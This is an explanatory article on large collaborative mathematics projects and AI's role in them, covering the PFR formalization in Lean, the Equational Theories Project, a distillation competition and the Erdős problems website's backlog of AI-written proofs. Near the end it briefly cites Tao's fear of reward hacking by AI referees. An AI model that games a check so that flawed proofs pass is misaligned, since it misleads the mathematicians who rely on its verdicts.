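1. Tao broke the proof into lemmas of about five lines and wrote them up in the blueprint, with a list of the earlier results that each one needed. The software drew these links as a dependency graph and colored each lemma by its status, with green for finished ones.
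2. Somebody wrote the lemma's statement in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
3. Tao listed the open lemmas in the chat, and volunteers claimed them by replying.
4. A volunteer proved the lemma on a private copy of the code and submitted it as a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared version. A server then compiled the project with the change.
5. If it compiled, a maintainer merged it, and Tao marked the lemma as finished.

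The general fibring identity is an example of how quickly a lemma could be formalized. The proof of PFR works with random variables instead of sets and measures their size by Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain a variable is. The identity breaks an entropy-based distance between two random variables into simpler parts. Tao put it first among the open tasks in *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), which he posted on the evening of November 22, and hinted that the proof would combine many lemmas the group already had. An hour later Aaron Anderson, a PhD student, offered to "take a stab" at it. The next day he reported that he had finished and was setting up the pull request, and he claimed the task of proving the special case needed for the next steps. Tao marked the identity as established.

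Volunteers could easily give up a task they had claimed. Shreyas Srinivas, who described himself as probably the biggest novice there, claimed a lemma about uniform random variables. He handed it back an hour and a half later because it was past his bedtime, and Sébastien Gouëzel proved it. On November 28 Tao posted a small extra task for surplus volunteers, and Morrison finished it in 46 minutes, as Hartnett recounts.

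Twenty-two days after the call for volunteers, on December 5, Lean accepted the whole proof without a `sorry`. In his closing message, *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023), Tao thanked 19 people by name and estimated that he had written about 5% of the code. The formalization revealed only very minor typos in the original paper.

Much of the work was preparation. Rémy Degenne had contributed more than 5,000 lines, all on the facts about entropy in the paper's appendix and, he thought, none on its main part.

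### Who writes the plan

Tao told Scientific American in *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'* that usually no more than five people could collaborate when everybody had to trust everybody else. More than 20 worked on PFR, where Lean checked the proof, and many of them didn't know the field or follow the whole argument. In a post from the time, Tao called this "decoupling". People who understood the proof could work on the blueprint without knowing Lean well, and Lean experts could fill in lemmas without understanding the proof.

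Lean couldn't check Tao's blueprint, which had mistakes. It listed conditional independence as finished before anyone had given a working definition, which held up other lemmas until Tao supplied one. He described another task as little more than combining inequalities, but it also needed an identity that nobody had proved. Some statements left out standard assumptions. Volunteers claimed tasks just by posting in a chat, so two of them once worked on the same lemma. None of these problems was serious, but people had to notice and fix them, and at one point Tao was racing to keep the plan ahead of the volunteers.

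Floris van Doorn, one of the formalizers, was impressed that an outsider could pick a single lemma and prove it without further context. Massot argued that vague mathematical understanding holds formalization back more than technical trouble with Lean, so a detailed blueprint speeds up everything after it. He wanted the blueprint's writers to get credit even if the proof wasn't theirs. Tao could write most of the PFR blueprint himself because the paper was short and elementary, but he expected a larger project to need a group just to write the blueprint.

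The comparison with Polymath favors the PFR formalization in one respect, because the PFR volunteers had a finished proof to work from, so Tao could list every remaining task. Polymath 8 was looking for a proof, and its plan changed whenever somebody had a better idea. PFR showed that strangers can share the work of checking a known argument. Tao tried machine checking on questions without known answers a year later, in the Equational Theories Project.

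PFR also had a famous leader. Massot pointed out that Tao could get 15 people at once, while other formalizations finished much more slowly. Massot estimated that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared online during the project's three weeks. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib initiative, asked whether formalizers would get credit on the job market. Tao offered to mention contributions in reference letters, though this helps only people who work with him.

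Volunteers later improved the theorem by formalizing arguments by Jyun-Jie Liao that lowered the exponent from 12 to 11 and then to 9. In *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0* (2025), Tao reported that Gouëzel had finished the reduction to 9. Reuse elsewhere has gone more slowly. Dillies spent two days in 2023 preparing the general material for Mathlib, but Mathlib does not yet include Shannon entropy, according to *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, the project's page on Lean's package index, Reservoir. The same page describes a short file that states the six main theorems using only Lean and Mathlib, so a reader can check what the project proved without learning its own definitions.

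### Blueprint tools and AI

The original software kept the blueprint and the Lean code in separate files, and people had to update both. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) attaches the blueprint's text to the code instead. It detects from the code which lemmas each proof uses and whether the proof still contains a `sorry`. In January 2026 PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, a community project on the prime number theorem, became the first outside project to adopt the tool, after about a day of conversion work.

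When Zhu and colleagues converted older blueprints, they found lemmas that nothing used and links that people had forgotten to draw. A missing link can also be a sign that a statement is wrong. Tao noticed that an AI's proof of one lemma about an Erdős problem used none of the lemmas around it, and the lemma was misstated even though Lean had accepted it.

The same paper describes a trial of AI on a version of Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. GPT-5 Pro wrote the blueprint, and Aristotle, an AI system for Lean proofs, tried to fill the gaps. After some revision, Aristotle proved all but three of the lemmas. The drafts had used the wrong notion of derivative at the endpoints of an interval, which made some intermediate statements false. A person corrected them and proved the remaining lemmas. Asking GPT-5 Pro to "refine" the blueprint hadn't reliably helped, partly because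 Aristotle reported which lemmas had failed but little about why.

Six months later, *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) assigned the planning to a dedicated AI agent. The agent's instructions are to write blueprints in pieces small enough for contributors to work on in parallel, and to keep them consistent with the code. They cite PFR as an example of this method. Such an agent could relieve people of the updating that kept Tao busy, though it could also keep a bad plan up to date.

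Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for formal proofs, has used a blueprint to formalize Polymath 8's bound of 246. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* (Aanegola, Alfarano et al.) describes how a team wrote out the definitions and lemmas, had the company's AxiomProver produce the Lean proofs, and then reorganized the code into a library. The paper lists 42 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, including Bhavik Mehta, who had also worked on PFR.

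The bound of 246 stood for 12 years, until five papers improved on it between August 30 and September 3, 2026, according to MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*. Stadlmann reached 240 with no disclosed use of AI. *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, built on her work to reach 212, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved 186. Lean checked only part of the two strongest results. The Lean proof of 212 assumed the estimates of how the primes are distributed, and the Lean proof of 186 assumed two established estimates. In both cases separate programs checked the numerical work, so the checking was divided in much the same places as the work in Polymath 8.

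## The Equational Theories Project: 22 million questions for people and machines

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project on September 25, 2024. He wanted to know whether strangers with a proof assistant could find new results as well as check old ones. Polymath 8 and the PFR formalization had each started from an existing proof, but this project started from 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions in algebra, most of them unanswered. In *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), Bolan, Breitner and colleagues describe how the participants answered every question in under seven months.

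### The questions

The questions are about rules for combining two things to get a third, such as adding two numbers or taking the distance between them. A magma is a set with one such rule and no further assumptions. If ∘ stands for the rule, a law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law, x∘y = y∘x, or the associative law, x∘(y∘z) = (x∘y)∘z. Apart from trivial rewordings, there are 4,694 laws that use ∘ at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that satisfies the first law also satisfies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

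One of the 22 million questions is whether the commutative law implies the associative law. On the whole numbers from 0 upward, the operation x∘y = |x − y|, the distance between x and y, is commutative because the distance is the same in either direction. But it is not associative, since (1∘2)∘3 = 1∘3 = 2, while 1∘(2∘3) = 1∘1 = 0. This one counterexample is enough to show that the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

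Proving that one law implies another requires an argument that covers every magma, including the infinite ones. For example, the law x = y∘z implies every other law. For any fixed y and z, every x must equal the single element y∘z, so the magma has only one element, and every law holds in a one-element magma. The same argument works for any law that has x alone on one side and no x on the other.

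Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 allow only one-element magmas, though some of these are much harder to recognize than others. One of the harder ones is x = (y∘x)∘((x∘z)∘z). People had found proofs for this law only with a computer's help, and the project's members rewrote one of those proofs so that people could read it.

### How a few proofs settled millions of questions

The participants could use the answers to some questions to settle others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C, because otherwise A would imply it too. The participants could also reverse the order of every product in both laws, which doesn't change whether the implication is true.

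About 37% of the implications, or 8.2 million, were true. The participants needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of these, and for 586,925 of the 13.9 million false ones. A single magma often disproved many implications at once, because no law it satisfies can imply a law it breaks. About 7 million of the true implications come from laws that hold only in one-element magmas, since each of these laws implies every other law.

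Lean checked the proofs in this smaller set. Programs outside Lean then worked out the remaining answers from them, because compiling 22 million separate theorems would have taken too long. Bolan and colleagues write that Lean could in principle check this step too. The step is simple enough that an error seems unlikely, but Lean has not verified all 22 million answers.

### The workflow

The organizers couldn't write a blueprint in advance because there was no known proof to split into lemmas. Instead, they used a public dashboard for much of what a blueprint would have done. It counted how many implications were settled, unknown or "conjectured", meaning that somebody had claimed an answer that Lean hadn't checked yet. A server updated the counts whenever the code changed. On another page, the Finite Magma Explorer, anyone could type in an operation table and see which laws it satisfied.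 If the table settled an open question, the page explained how to submit it.

Otherwise the routine was much like PFR's, with more of it automated. An organizer turned ideas from the Lean chat forum into tasks on GitHub, a volunteer claimed a task with a comment, and a script made sure only one person held it at a time. The server ran two extra checking programs on each submission, partly to guard against proofs that exploit a loophole in Lean.

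Because nobody had to track the claims by hand, the organizers had more time to review code and help people who were stuck. The volunteers formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem have since adopted the system. More than fifty people contributed, and 34 of them are authors on the paper. They include Pace Nielsen, who had worked on Polymath 8, and Shreyas Srinivas, the self-described novice from PFR. A companion document lists what each author did, which a hiring committee usually can't learn from a long list of names.

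The maintainers still had a lot to do. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the principal investigator and senior postdocs of a large experiment, because maintainers need to understand the mathematics, the software and the overall plan. The project began with too few maintainers, so participants built their own theory of free magmas (roughly, the collections of all expressions one can write with ∘) before noticing that Mathlib already had one. By then they thought switching wasn't worth the effort. Bolan and colleagues recommend appointing maintainers before inviting volunteers.

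### Cheapest tool first

At Stanford, Tao drew a general rule from the project, which is to start with the tools that use the fewest resources and save human experts and the strongest AI models for the problems that are left. The paper's figures show how much the less demanding tools can do.

| Tool | What it can settle | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every operation table with up to four elements | 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications | 165 hours of processor time |
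| Prover9, an automated theorem prover | All 8.2 million true implications | At most a second per law, with a few exceptions |
| Larger tables and standard constructions that programs can scan | Most of the other 223,000 false implications | Depends heavily on the user's skill |
| People, with help from provers | About two dozen false implications that each needed a construction of its own | Up to several months each |

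There are about 4.3 billion tables with up to four elements, and 524 of them were enough for the first row. With five elements there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables, too many to try, so participants looked for tables with a pattern. One useful pattern is x∘y = ax + by in clock arithmetic. For example, let x∘y be the remainder of x + 7y after division by 11. This rule satisfies the law x = y∘(((x∘y)∘x)∘y). Here x∘y is x + 7y, so (x∘y)∘x is 8x + 7y, and combining that with y gives 8x + 14y. The right-hand side is therefore y + 7(8x + 14y) = 56x + 99y. Since 56 is one more than a multiple of 11 and 99 is a multiple of 11, the remainder is x, and the law holds. But 1∘1 = 8, so x = x∘x fails, and the first law doesn't imply the second. A program can test thousands of such rules.

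Automated theorem provers handled the true implications. These programs are older than language models and search for proofs by fixed rules. Vampire, for example, assumes that the claim is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Because such programs have bugs, the participants wrote scripts that turned each proof into Lean code. More than once, a user typed a condition into Prover9 with the "for all" in the wrong place and got a "proof" of an implication that was still open.

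By October 16, 2024, three weeks after the launch, only 362 implications were unknown. The last of them took until April 14, 2025. The hardest problem was to show that x = (y∘y)∘((y∘x)∘y) doesn't imply x = x∘((x∘x)∘(x∘x)). The counterexample took several months to construct and formalize, and the Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long. In many hard cases, participants showed that one law doesn't imply another by using a greedy construction, which fills in an infinite operation table one entry at a time, with rules that keep each new entry from breaking the first law. If the rules leave enough freedom, participants can choose entries that break the second law.

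The rule of trying low-effort tools first has a drawback, because a quick answer can stop people from looking for an interesting one. Bolan and colleagues suspect that they missed more illuminating proofs of some implications because the provers had already settled them. In one case, they developed a theory of how expressions factor under the law x = x∘((y∘z)∘(x∘z)) before finding finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. They write that nobody would have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first. This is a small example of Tao's worry about implicit goals, from a project he designed.

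Knowing which tool will solve a problem most easily also takes skill. For one implication, the participants couldn't find a finite counterexample by search, so they used theory to build one with 232 elements. Later they learned to give the search program some easy consequences of the law as extra clues, which cut the time to rule out all tables with 11 elements from more than seven hours to less than a second. The smallest counterexamples had 15 elements. A project that lacks experts in old software may therefore assign people, or an expensive AI model, to problems that a free program could solve.

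### The small part that language models played

Early on, some participants hoped that language models would write many of the proofs. In practice the models mainly helped write code for the web pages and complete lines of Lean. In one case ChatGPT guessed a set of simplification rules for a law, and the participants then verified the rules and settled every implication from that law. For most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing that people hadn't already thought of.

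Another kind of AI, a small neural network of a type more common in image recognition, was surprisingly good at guessing. After the participants trained it on part of the answers, it predicted the others with 99.7% accuracy. Trained on only 0.1% of the answers, or about 22,000 pairs, it still got 92.2% right. The network couldn't settle any of the questions, because it gives no reasons and 99.7% accuracy still means about 66,000 wrong answers. But people could use its predictions to decide whether to look first for a proof or a counterexample.

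Language models have improved since. Tao said at Stanford that by spring 2026, frontier models could solve 99.9% of the questions and supply Lean proofs, but took about 30 minutes for each. At that speed, one model answering all 22 million in sequence would need more than 1,250 years.

AI also settled the project's last open question. Some implications hold in every finite magma but fail in an infinite one, so the participants had added the finite version of each question as a second goal. They found 820 of these extra implications, and by the end of 2025 the only question still open, apart from its mirror image, was whether x = y∘(x∘((y∘x)∘y)) implies x = ((x∘x)∘x)∘x in every finite magma. The greedy construction gives only infinite counterexamples, and the participants guessed that a finite one existed but couldn't find it. *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (2026), David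 Roberts's post on theHigherGeometer, reports that somebody announced one on the Lean chat forum on December 7, 2026. It had 377 elements, and within hours there was another with 197. AI found the counterexample, but Roberts stresses that people had spent a year or more collecting magmas that satisfy the first law. The operation table of the smaller magma has 38,809 entries, so a short program can check the result even if nobody knows how the AI arrived at it.

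### The distillation challenge

Once the answers existed, Tao used them for a different test, a competition he launched on March 14, 2026 with Damek Davis, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania. He described it on his blog, What's new, in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026). The SAIR Foundation (Science and AI Research), whose board Tao sits on, hosted the competition and supplied the computing power. The transcript of Tao's Stanford talk misnames Davis as "Dick Davis" and the foundation as the Simons Foundation.

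In the first stage, contestants wrote cheat sheets, like the single page of notes that some teachers allow in an exam. They had up to 10 kilobytes of text for advice on the 22 million questions. The organizers would give this text to cheap open models along with each question, and the models only had to answer true or false. Without help the models scored about 50 to 55%, and Tao's post reported 55 to 60% with the early cheat sheets. When the stage ended that spring, the best cheat sheets reached 80 to 90%.

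How good that is depends on the mix of questions. *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, by the contestant debtirthasaha, explains that the main practice set had 500 true and 500 false implications, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. On all 22 million, always answering "false" would score about 63%. The small neural network did better than the cheat sheets, though on a different mix and after training on many answers. The advantage of a cheat sheet is that people can read it, and Tao hoped that the winning ones would record the most productive techniques, perhaps including some that work elsewhere in mathematics.

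A model can guess well without a reason, so the second stage required proofs. An answer of "true" now needs a Lean proof, and an answer of "false" needs a magma that Lean can confirm as a counterexample. False implications usually have a small finite counterexample, but 820 of them fail only in infinite magmas. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of the first stage, treats false cases as easier on the mistaken ground that a small finite counterexample always exists.

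Contestants submit a program that can search by itself and call a language model within a limited budget. SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* offers two tracks. In one, the program gets an hour for each problem. In the other, it gets about 100 problems and half the standard time and text allowance, so it has to decide which problems to skip. The organizers' simple demonstration program solves 40 to 50% of the main practice set by brute force, without calling a language model.

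The judging program writes the formal statement, so a contestant can't win by proving something easier. The final test includes laws that use ∘ five times, which the Equational Theories Project didn't cover, so contestants can't just copy its proofs.

The published entries look much like the original project. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) describes a solver that can search recklessly because a wrong proof earns nothing and does no harm. *Rózsa* (2026) describes one that uses a language model only as an optional fallback. Its introduction also mentions another entry that combines Vampire-style reasoning with a systematic search for finite counterexamples. These contestants had a budget and could choose their own methods, and they put the old tools first, as Tao had recommended.

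### Subjects without millions of similar questions

Bolan and colleagues credit the project's success largely to its choice of questions. Everyone could see the goal and measure progress toward it. Participants could work on one technique without understanding the others, and they needed little advanced mathematics. The questions also ranged from trivial to very hard, so a method that failed on the hard ones still settled some easy ones, and people learned from that. In September 2025, Tao (2025) counted only a handful of projects organized this way that had proved new theorems. Another was the Busy Beaver Challenge, whose volunteers analyzed about 180 million Turing machines (very simple computer programs) and proved that a machine of a certain size can run for at most 47,176,870 steps if it ever stops.

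Similar projects have appeared since. Chiou reports in *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* that in 2026 amateurs and mathematicians worked quickly through all 25,000 cases of one inverse Galois problem. Inverse Galois problems concern whether given patterns of symmetry can come from the solutions of a polynomial equation.

The most similar project is SEMIBASE, which Araújo, Hůla and colleagues describe in *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*. It studies semigroups, which are magmas that satisfy the associative law, and aims to determine whether each one has a finite list of laws that implies every other law that holds in it. SEMIBASE has settled the question for all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements, and four of them have no such list. AI agents wrote the proofs, another agent rebuilt them from source, and Lean checked them. The five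 researchers chose the targets, approved changes and restarted stalled agents, using about 1,100 prompts over three months.

SEMIBASE shows that the design works without a crowd, which is awkward for Tao, because he wanted such projects partly to bring a broad community into research. Volunteers did contribute more than labor to the Equational Theories Project, and one introduced a theory of simplification rules that the first participants hadn't known about. An AI model could probably suggest it today, since it was in the literature. The better reason to invite people may be that they enjoy the work and learn from it, in which case speed matters less.

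The design is harder to apply to unrelated problems. All 4,694 laws in Tao's project rest on a single definition, that of a magma, which takes a line or two of Lean. Anyone who checks that definition and the code that lists the laws has in effect checked 22 million statements. By contrast, the PFR volunteers needed several days just to settle on definitions for entropy, and in a collection of unrelated problems, each one needs that kind of care.

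The website Left to Solve invites people to point their AI agents at 45,232 open problems, and in early December 2026 news outlets reported that 2,616 had been solved. The blog Number 10 replied in *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) that thousands of machine-accepted answers still needed human review, and that reviewers had already found that many addressed the wrong question. The blog is openly hostile to the site, but Lean can't catch a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem.

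The map of all the implications has been more useful than individual answers, such as whether law 1437 implies law 4269, which hardly anyone needs to know. Researchers have reused the map in the distillation challenge and in *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026), which starts from the project's graph to place the theories in a geometric space. The map also led participants to unexpected structures. One family of finite magmas, the weak central groupoids, seems to come only in sizes n² and 2n², but nobody has proved this. There are few enough questions like this that people can still work on them in the traditional way, without having to wait for someone to read their work.

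A single deep conjecture doesn't split up so well, because its lemmas matter only if the plan that connects them is right. In Tao's project, a failed attempt at one implication didn't affect the other 22 million. But some deep problems have a part that does split up, such as the search for narrow admissible lists in Polymath 8, and machines could now do most of the work on a part like that.

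## The Erdős problems website: a forum that accepts AI work

In the Equational Theories Project, Lean could check every answer the same way because all the questions rested on one definition. The Erdős problems website lists more than 1,200 separate problems, and many of the answers arrive as prose that a person has to read. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered cash prizes for solving them. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, launched the site in 2023 to track which ones people had solved.

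### How the site works

Bloom started with a couple of hundred problems and had ChatGPT write the site's code, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to pick the most sensible version of each. Every problem has a page with its status and history. Readers can mark a problem as difficult or tractable, or say they are working on it. In August 2025 Bloom added a discussion thread to each page.

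The threads let strangers work together. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on Problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Tao replied the same day that he had found a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him in the thread that the proof was right.

The site's policy welcomes some kinds of AI contribution, including solutions. Volunteers record these contributions on a wiki, which sorts them by kind and has a section for proofs "pending assessment". At Stanford, Tao listed other uses that had helped, such as finding old papers, formalizing known proofs, condensing long ones and improving constants.

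Finding old papers matters because a problem the site lists as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten such problems. That December two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, mistook a solved problem for an open one. On Christmas morning Barreto posted an AI proof for Problem 333 and called the problem, to the best of their knowledge, the first that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. By January 4 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody found an earlier one.

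### Counting the solutions

Tao said the site listed about 380 problems as solved in September 2025. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the site's database from that month until October 17, 2026, when it listed 576 problems as solved and 645 as unsolved. There were 640 unsolved problems at the start, and the number hardly changed because Bloom kept adding new ones.

| Period | Problems newly marked as solved |
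|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 |
| November 2025 | 3 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | 49 |
| February and March 2026 | 16 |
| April and May 2026 | 41 |
| June to September 2026 | 34 |
| October 1 to 17, 2026 | 0 |

These figures leave out problems that already had a solution when Bloom added them. Tao described a chaotic burst in early 2026 in which people and AI systems solved about 50 problems, which fits the 49 for December and January. Progress then slowed because several AI systems and many people had by then looked at all the easy problems. Tao credited much of the spring revival to GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model, found one of the main solutions in April, and the best-known one, to the unit distance problem in May, came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Willems warns that model release dates don't show which model, if any, helped with a problem.

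The October count of zero is misleading. OpenAI released over 700 proofs on October 6, some of them for problems on the site, but by October 17 the database had not marked any more problems as solved. The total of 576 is therefore probably too low.

### Successes and attempts

These totals don't show how often AI fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." He also objected that people seldom disclose the cost of a solution, how much a mathematician steered the model, or how much of the answer was already in the literature.

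Systematic sweeps avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers choose the problems in advance and report on all of them. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In March Tao put the success rate of such sweeps at 1 to 2%. The January sweep falls in that range if the forgotten solutions count, but its new solutions alone come to about 0.6%.

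DeepMind's sweep in May, described in the background section, had the more impressive score of 9 out of 353, but the 353 were formal statements, and one problem could have several. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine successes covered seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously solved four of them. For example, it had settled only two of the three parts of Problem 12 and proved only a variant of Problem 138.

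Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. He and Bloom made a harder test from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting, and he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that caliber. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to supply a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. The test may underestimate mathematical ability, because a model may have found a correct argument but failed to formalize it within the budget.

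By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these. That is a quarter of the hardest problems in under three months, a much bigger change than the monthly totals suggest. This figure isn't a success rate in Tao's sense, though, because it includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts.

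### One proof from posting to acceptance

In his Stanford talk, Tao illustrated bad exposition with GPT's proof for Problem 1196, which rederived Mertens's theorem without naming it. The transcript has an extra digit in the problem number, but Bloom confirms the number in *Erdős Problem #1196* and credits GPT-5.4 Pro, "prompted by Price".

The problem is about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for every member n. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had come closest, proving a limit of about 1.399 instead of 1.

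Price knew none of this when he typed the problem into ChatGPT on April 13, 2026. "I was just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes," he said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up. Price sent it to Barreto, who saw that it might be important and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant.

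After the experts had cleaned it up, the idea was short enough to explain. You start with a number n and divide it by a randomly chosen prime power that divides n, where each power of a prime p has probability log p / log n. Starting from 12, you get 6 with probability 28% (dividing by 2), 3 with probability 28% (dividing by 4) and 4 with probability 44% (dividing by 3). The probabilities add up to 1 because the logarithms of a number's prime factors add up to the logarithm of the number.

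Suppose water flows from each number to its divisors in these proportions, with an amount 1/(n log n) leaving each n. Mertens's theorem shows that n also receives almost exactly this amount from its multiples, so almost no water is gained or lost, and that the total flowing from numbers of at least x to numbers below x is about 1. Water that passes through one member of a primitive set can't pass through another, since one of them would then divide the other. The set's score is the sum of the amounts flowing through its members, so it is at most about 1.

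Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which loses too much. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one."

Math Inc. formalized a version of the proof in Lean, and Bloom's page now gives the problem's status as "PROVED (LEAN)". Meanwhile, people in the thread looked for simpler arguments and further uses. On May 4, three weeks after Price's prompt, eight authors including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao posted *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the method to prove another conjecture from 1966, Problem 1217, and gives a shorter proof of a theorem from Lichtman's doctoral thesis. In his announcement, Tao (*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, 2026) wrote that AI had made generation and verification extremely rapid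 in this case, while digestion remained slower and needed experts.

Tao also wanted to know how the model had found the idea. Price shared the chat, but its summary of the model's reasoning never mentioned the crucial choice of probabilities. Tao suspected survivor bias, since people were running thousands of attempts on the site's problems and mostly reporting the ones that worked. He asked people to repeat the runs on Problem 1196, announcing them in advance and reporting the results whatever the outcome.

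The company Arb Research gave Tao ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro. Eight produced a claimed proof, and almost all of the ten used some kind of random chain of divisors, though none highlighted the one in Price's proof. This is weaker evidence than runs from before publication, because the original solution was already public and the models were only asked to stay off the internet. Still, it suggests that a model with an average success rate of 1 to 2% can solve a few problems almost every time and many others almost never.

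### The backlog

Experts wanted to read the proof of Problem 1196 because the problem had a famous history and Lichtman had spent years on it. Most AI proofs on the site have neither advantage. The wiki's list of contributions pending assessment used to have one or two entries, but it had grown to 20 by the time of Tao's Stanford talk.

Tao read out a typical post. The poster had used GPT many times, had a result that had passed several AI checks, and asked the forum to verify the details because he or she didn't have time. When such posts were rare, volunteers would spend an hour on one. Others have little reason to clean up the solution, since the poster has already claimed it. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages written and checked by AI, and that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

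Reading even twenty proofs takes specialists. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how the First Proof project recruited 30 experts to referee 39 AI submissions, with two or three on each. The Erdős site relies on whoever chooses to take part, and some of its best readers have left. By August, Tao had stepped away from the site to focus on his own work. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, had stopped working on them because he saw no point once AI could solve them.

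An unread post can still be useful. In the thread under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858*, someone posted a solution and warned that it was messy because it had taken repeated exchanges with several copies of GPT-5.4 Pro. Alexeev and colleagues cite Przemek Chojecki's solution to the same problem, found with GPT-5.4 and methods like theirs.

### Three ways to shorten the queue

Tao suggested that volunteers could require a Lean proof before they look at an AI solution. This would remove most wrong proofs, and posters can meet the requirement much more easily than they used to. According to Willems's figures, under 1% of the solved problems had a Lean solution in September 2025, compared with 54% in October 2026. The number of solved problems without one fell from 349 to 263, even though the total grew.

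A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the intended question has been answered. Google DeepMind's shared collection, Formal Conjectures, has Lean statements for many of the site's problems, and a checker can require a proof of exactly that statement. But someone has to decide what an ambiguous problem means. For Problem 741, DeepMind's agent disproved the claim under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. Lean also can't check whether a result is new. A formal proof for Problem 333 would have compiled even though Erdős had already settled the question in 1977. Even a new, correct proof of the right statement would still need a reader to explain it, so the backlog would shift from checking proofs to digesting them.

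Bloom could also limit how much each person posts, so that posters would have to choose their best work and nobody could fill the queue alone. But this wouldn't stop a 200-page paper, and it would do little if hundreds of people each posted one proof. A stricter option is the rule from Tao's August essay, that authors must be able to give an expert talk on their proof. Van Doorn could do this easily, since he simplifies and generalizes what the models give him before he writes it up. Price would struggle, because he says he can't verify the solutions he gets. Under that rule, the forum would have lost the proof of Problem 1196, or at least had to wait until Barreto found an expert to vouch for it. The milder rule, under which a problem stays open until somebody can explain the proof, would have let the forum keep it.

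AI referees are already part of the process, which limits how much more they can help. Price asks a fresh copy of the chatbot to look for mistakes in each solution, and repeats this until the proof seems to hold. The typical post in the backlog had also passed AI checks. Tao's fear of reward hacking is another reason not to rely on AI referees.

In the thread on Problem 1196, one user had ChatGPT draw a poster about the result and asked the forum to report any serious errors. Another user, with GPT-5.5's help, found several, including a wrong account of how the random steps work. The first user corrected the poster, and the second then had to explain a remaining mistake about a probability. AI caught most of the errors, but the exchange still took a person's time. AI referees may be most useful for searching the literature, since a person can confirm what they find by opening the old paper.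 Barreto asked for more of these searches after his mistake with Problem 333.

### MathOverflow's stricter rule

MathOverflow, the question-and-answer site, keeps most AI work out. Under its policy, *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete a post whose mathematics they judge to be AI-generated, and its author will lose any reputation points earned from it. Repeat offenders may get a warning or a suspension. The rule also covers text that an AI tool wrote only in part.

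MathOverflow has avoided the Erdős site's congestion, but what it has lost is hard to measure because nobody counts the answers people never posted. Its rule would probably have led moderators to delete Price's proof, and the experts might never have seen it. The rule also depends on moderators recognizing AI mathematics. They can spot a pasted chatbot answer more easily than an AI's idea that a competent person has rewritten, so the rule mainly stops people who don't understand what they are posting, who also make the most work for others.

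The strict rule suits a site where people ask questions and expect to discuss the answers with those who wrote them. The Erdős site exists to find out which problems have solutions, and a correct proof helps no matter who posts it. Its looser policy has brought in more solutions, including one with a new method, and has given people like van Doorn and Price a way into research. It has also made the site less rewarding for some of the experts who used to read other people's proofs. Van Doorn still enjoys working out what the models have found, and he told Quanta that people now write to him with ideas to think about together.

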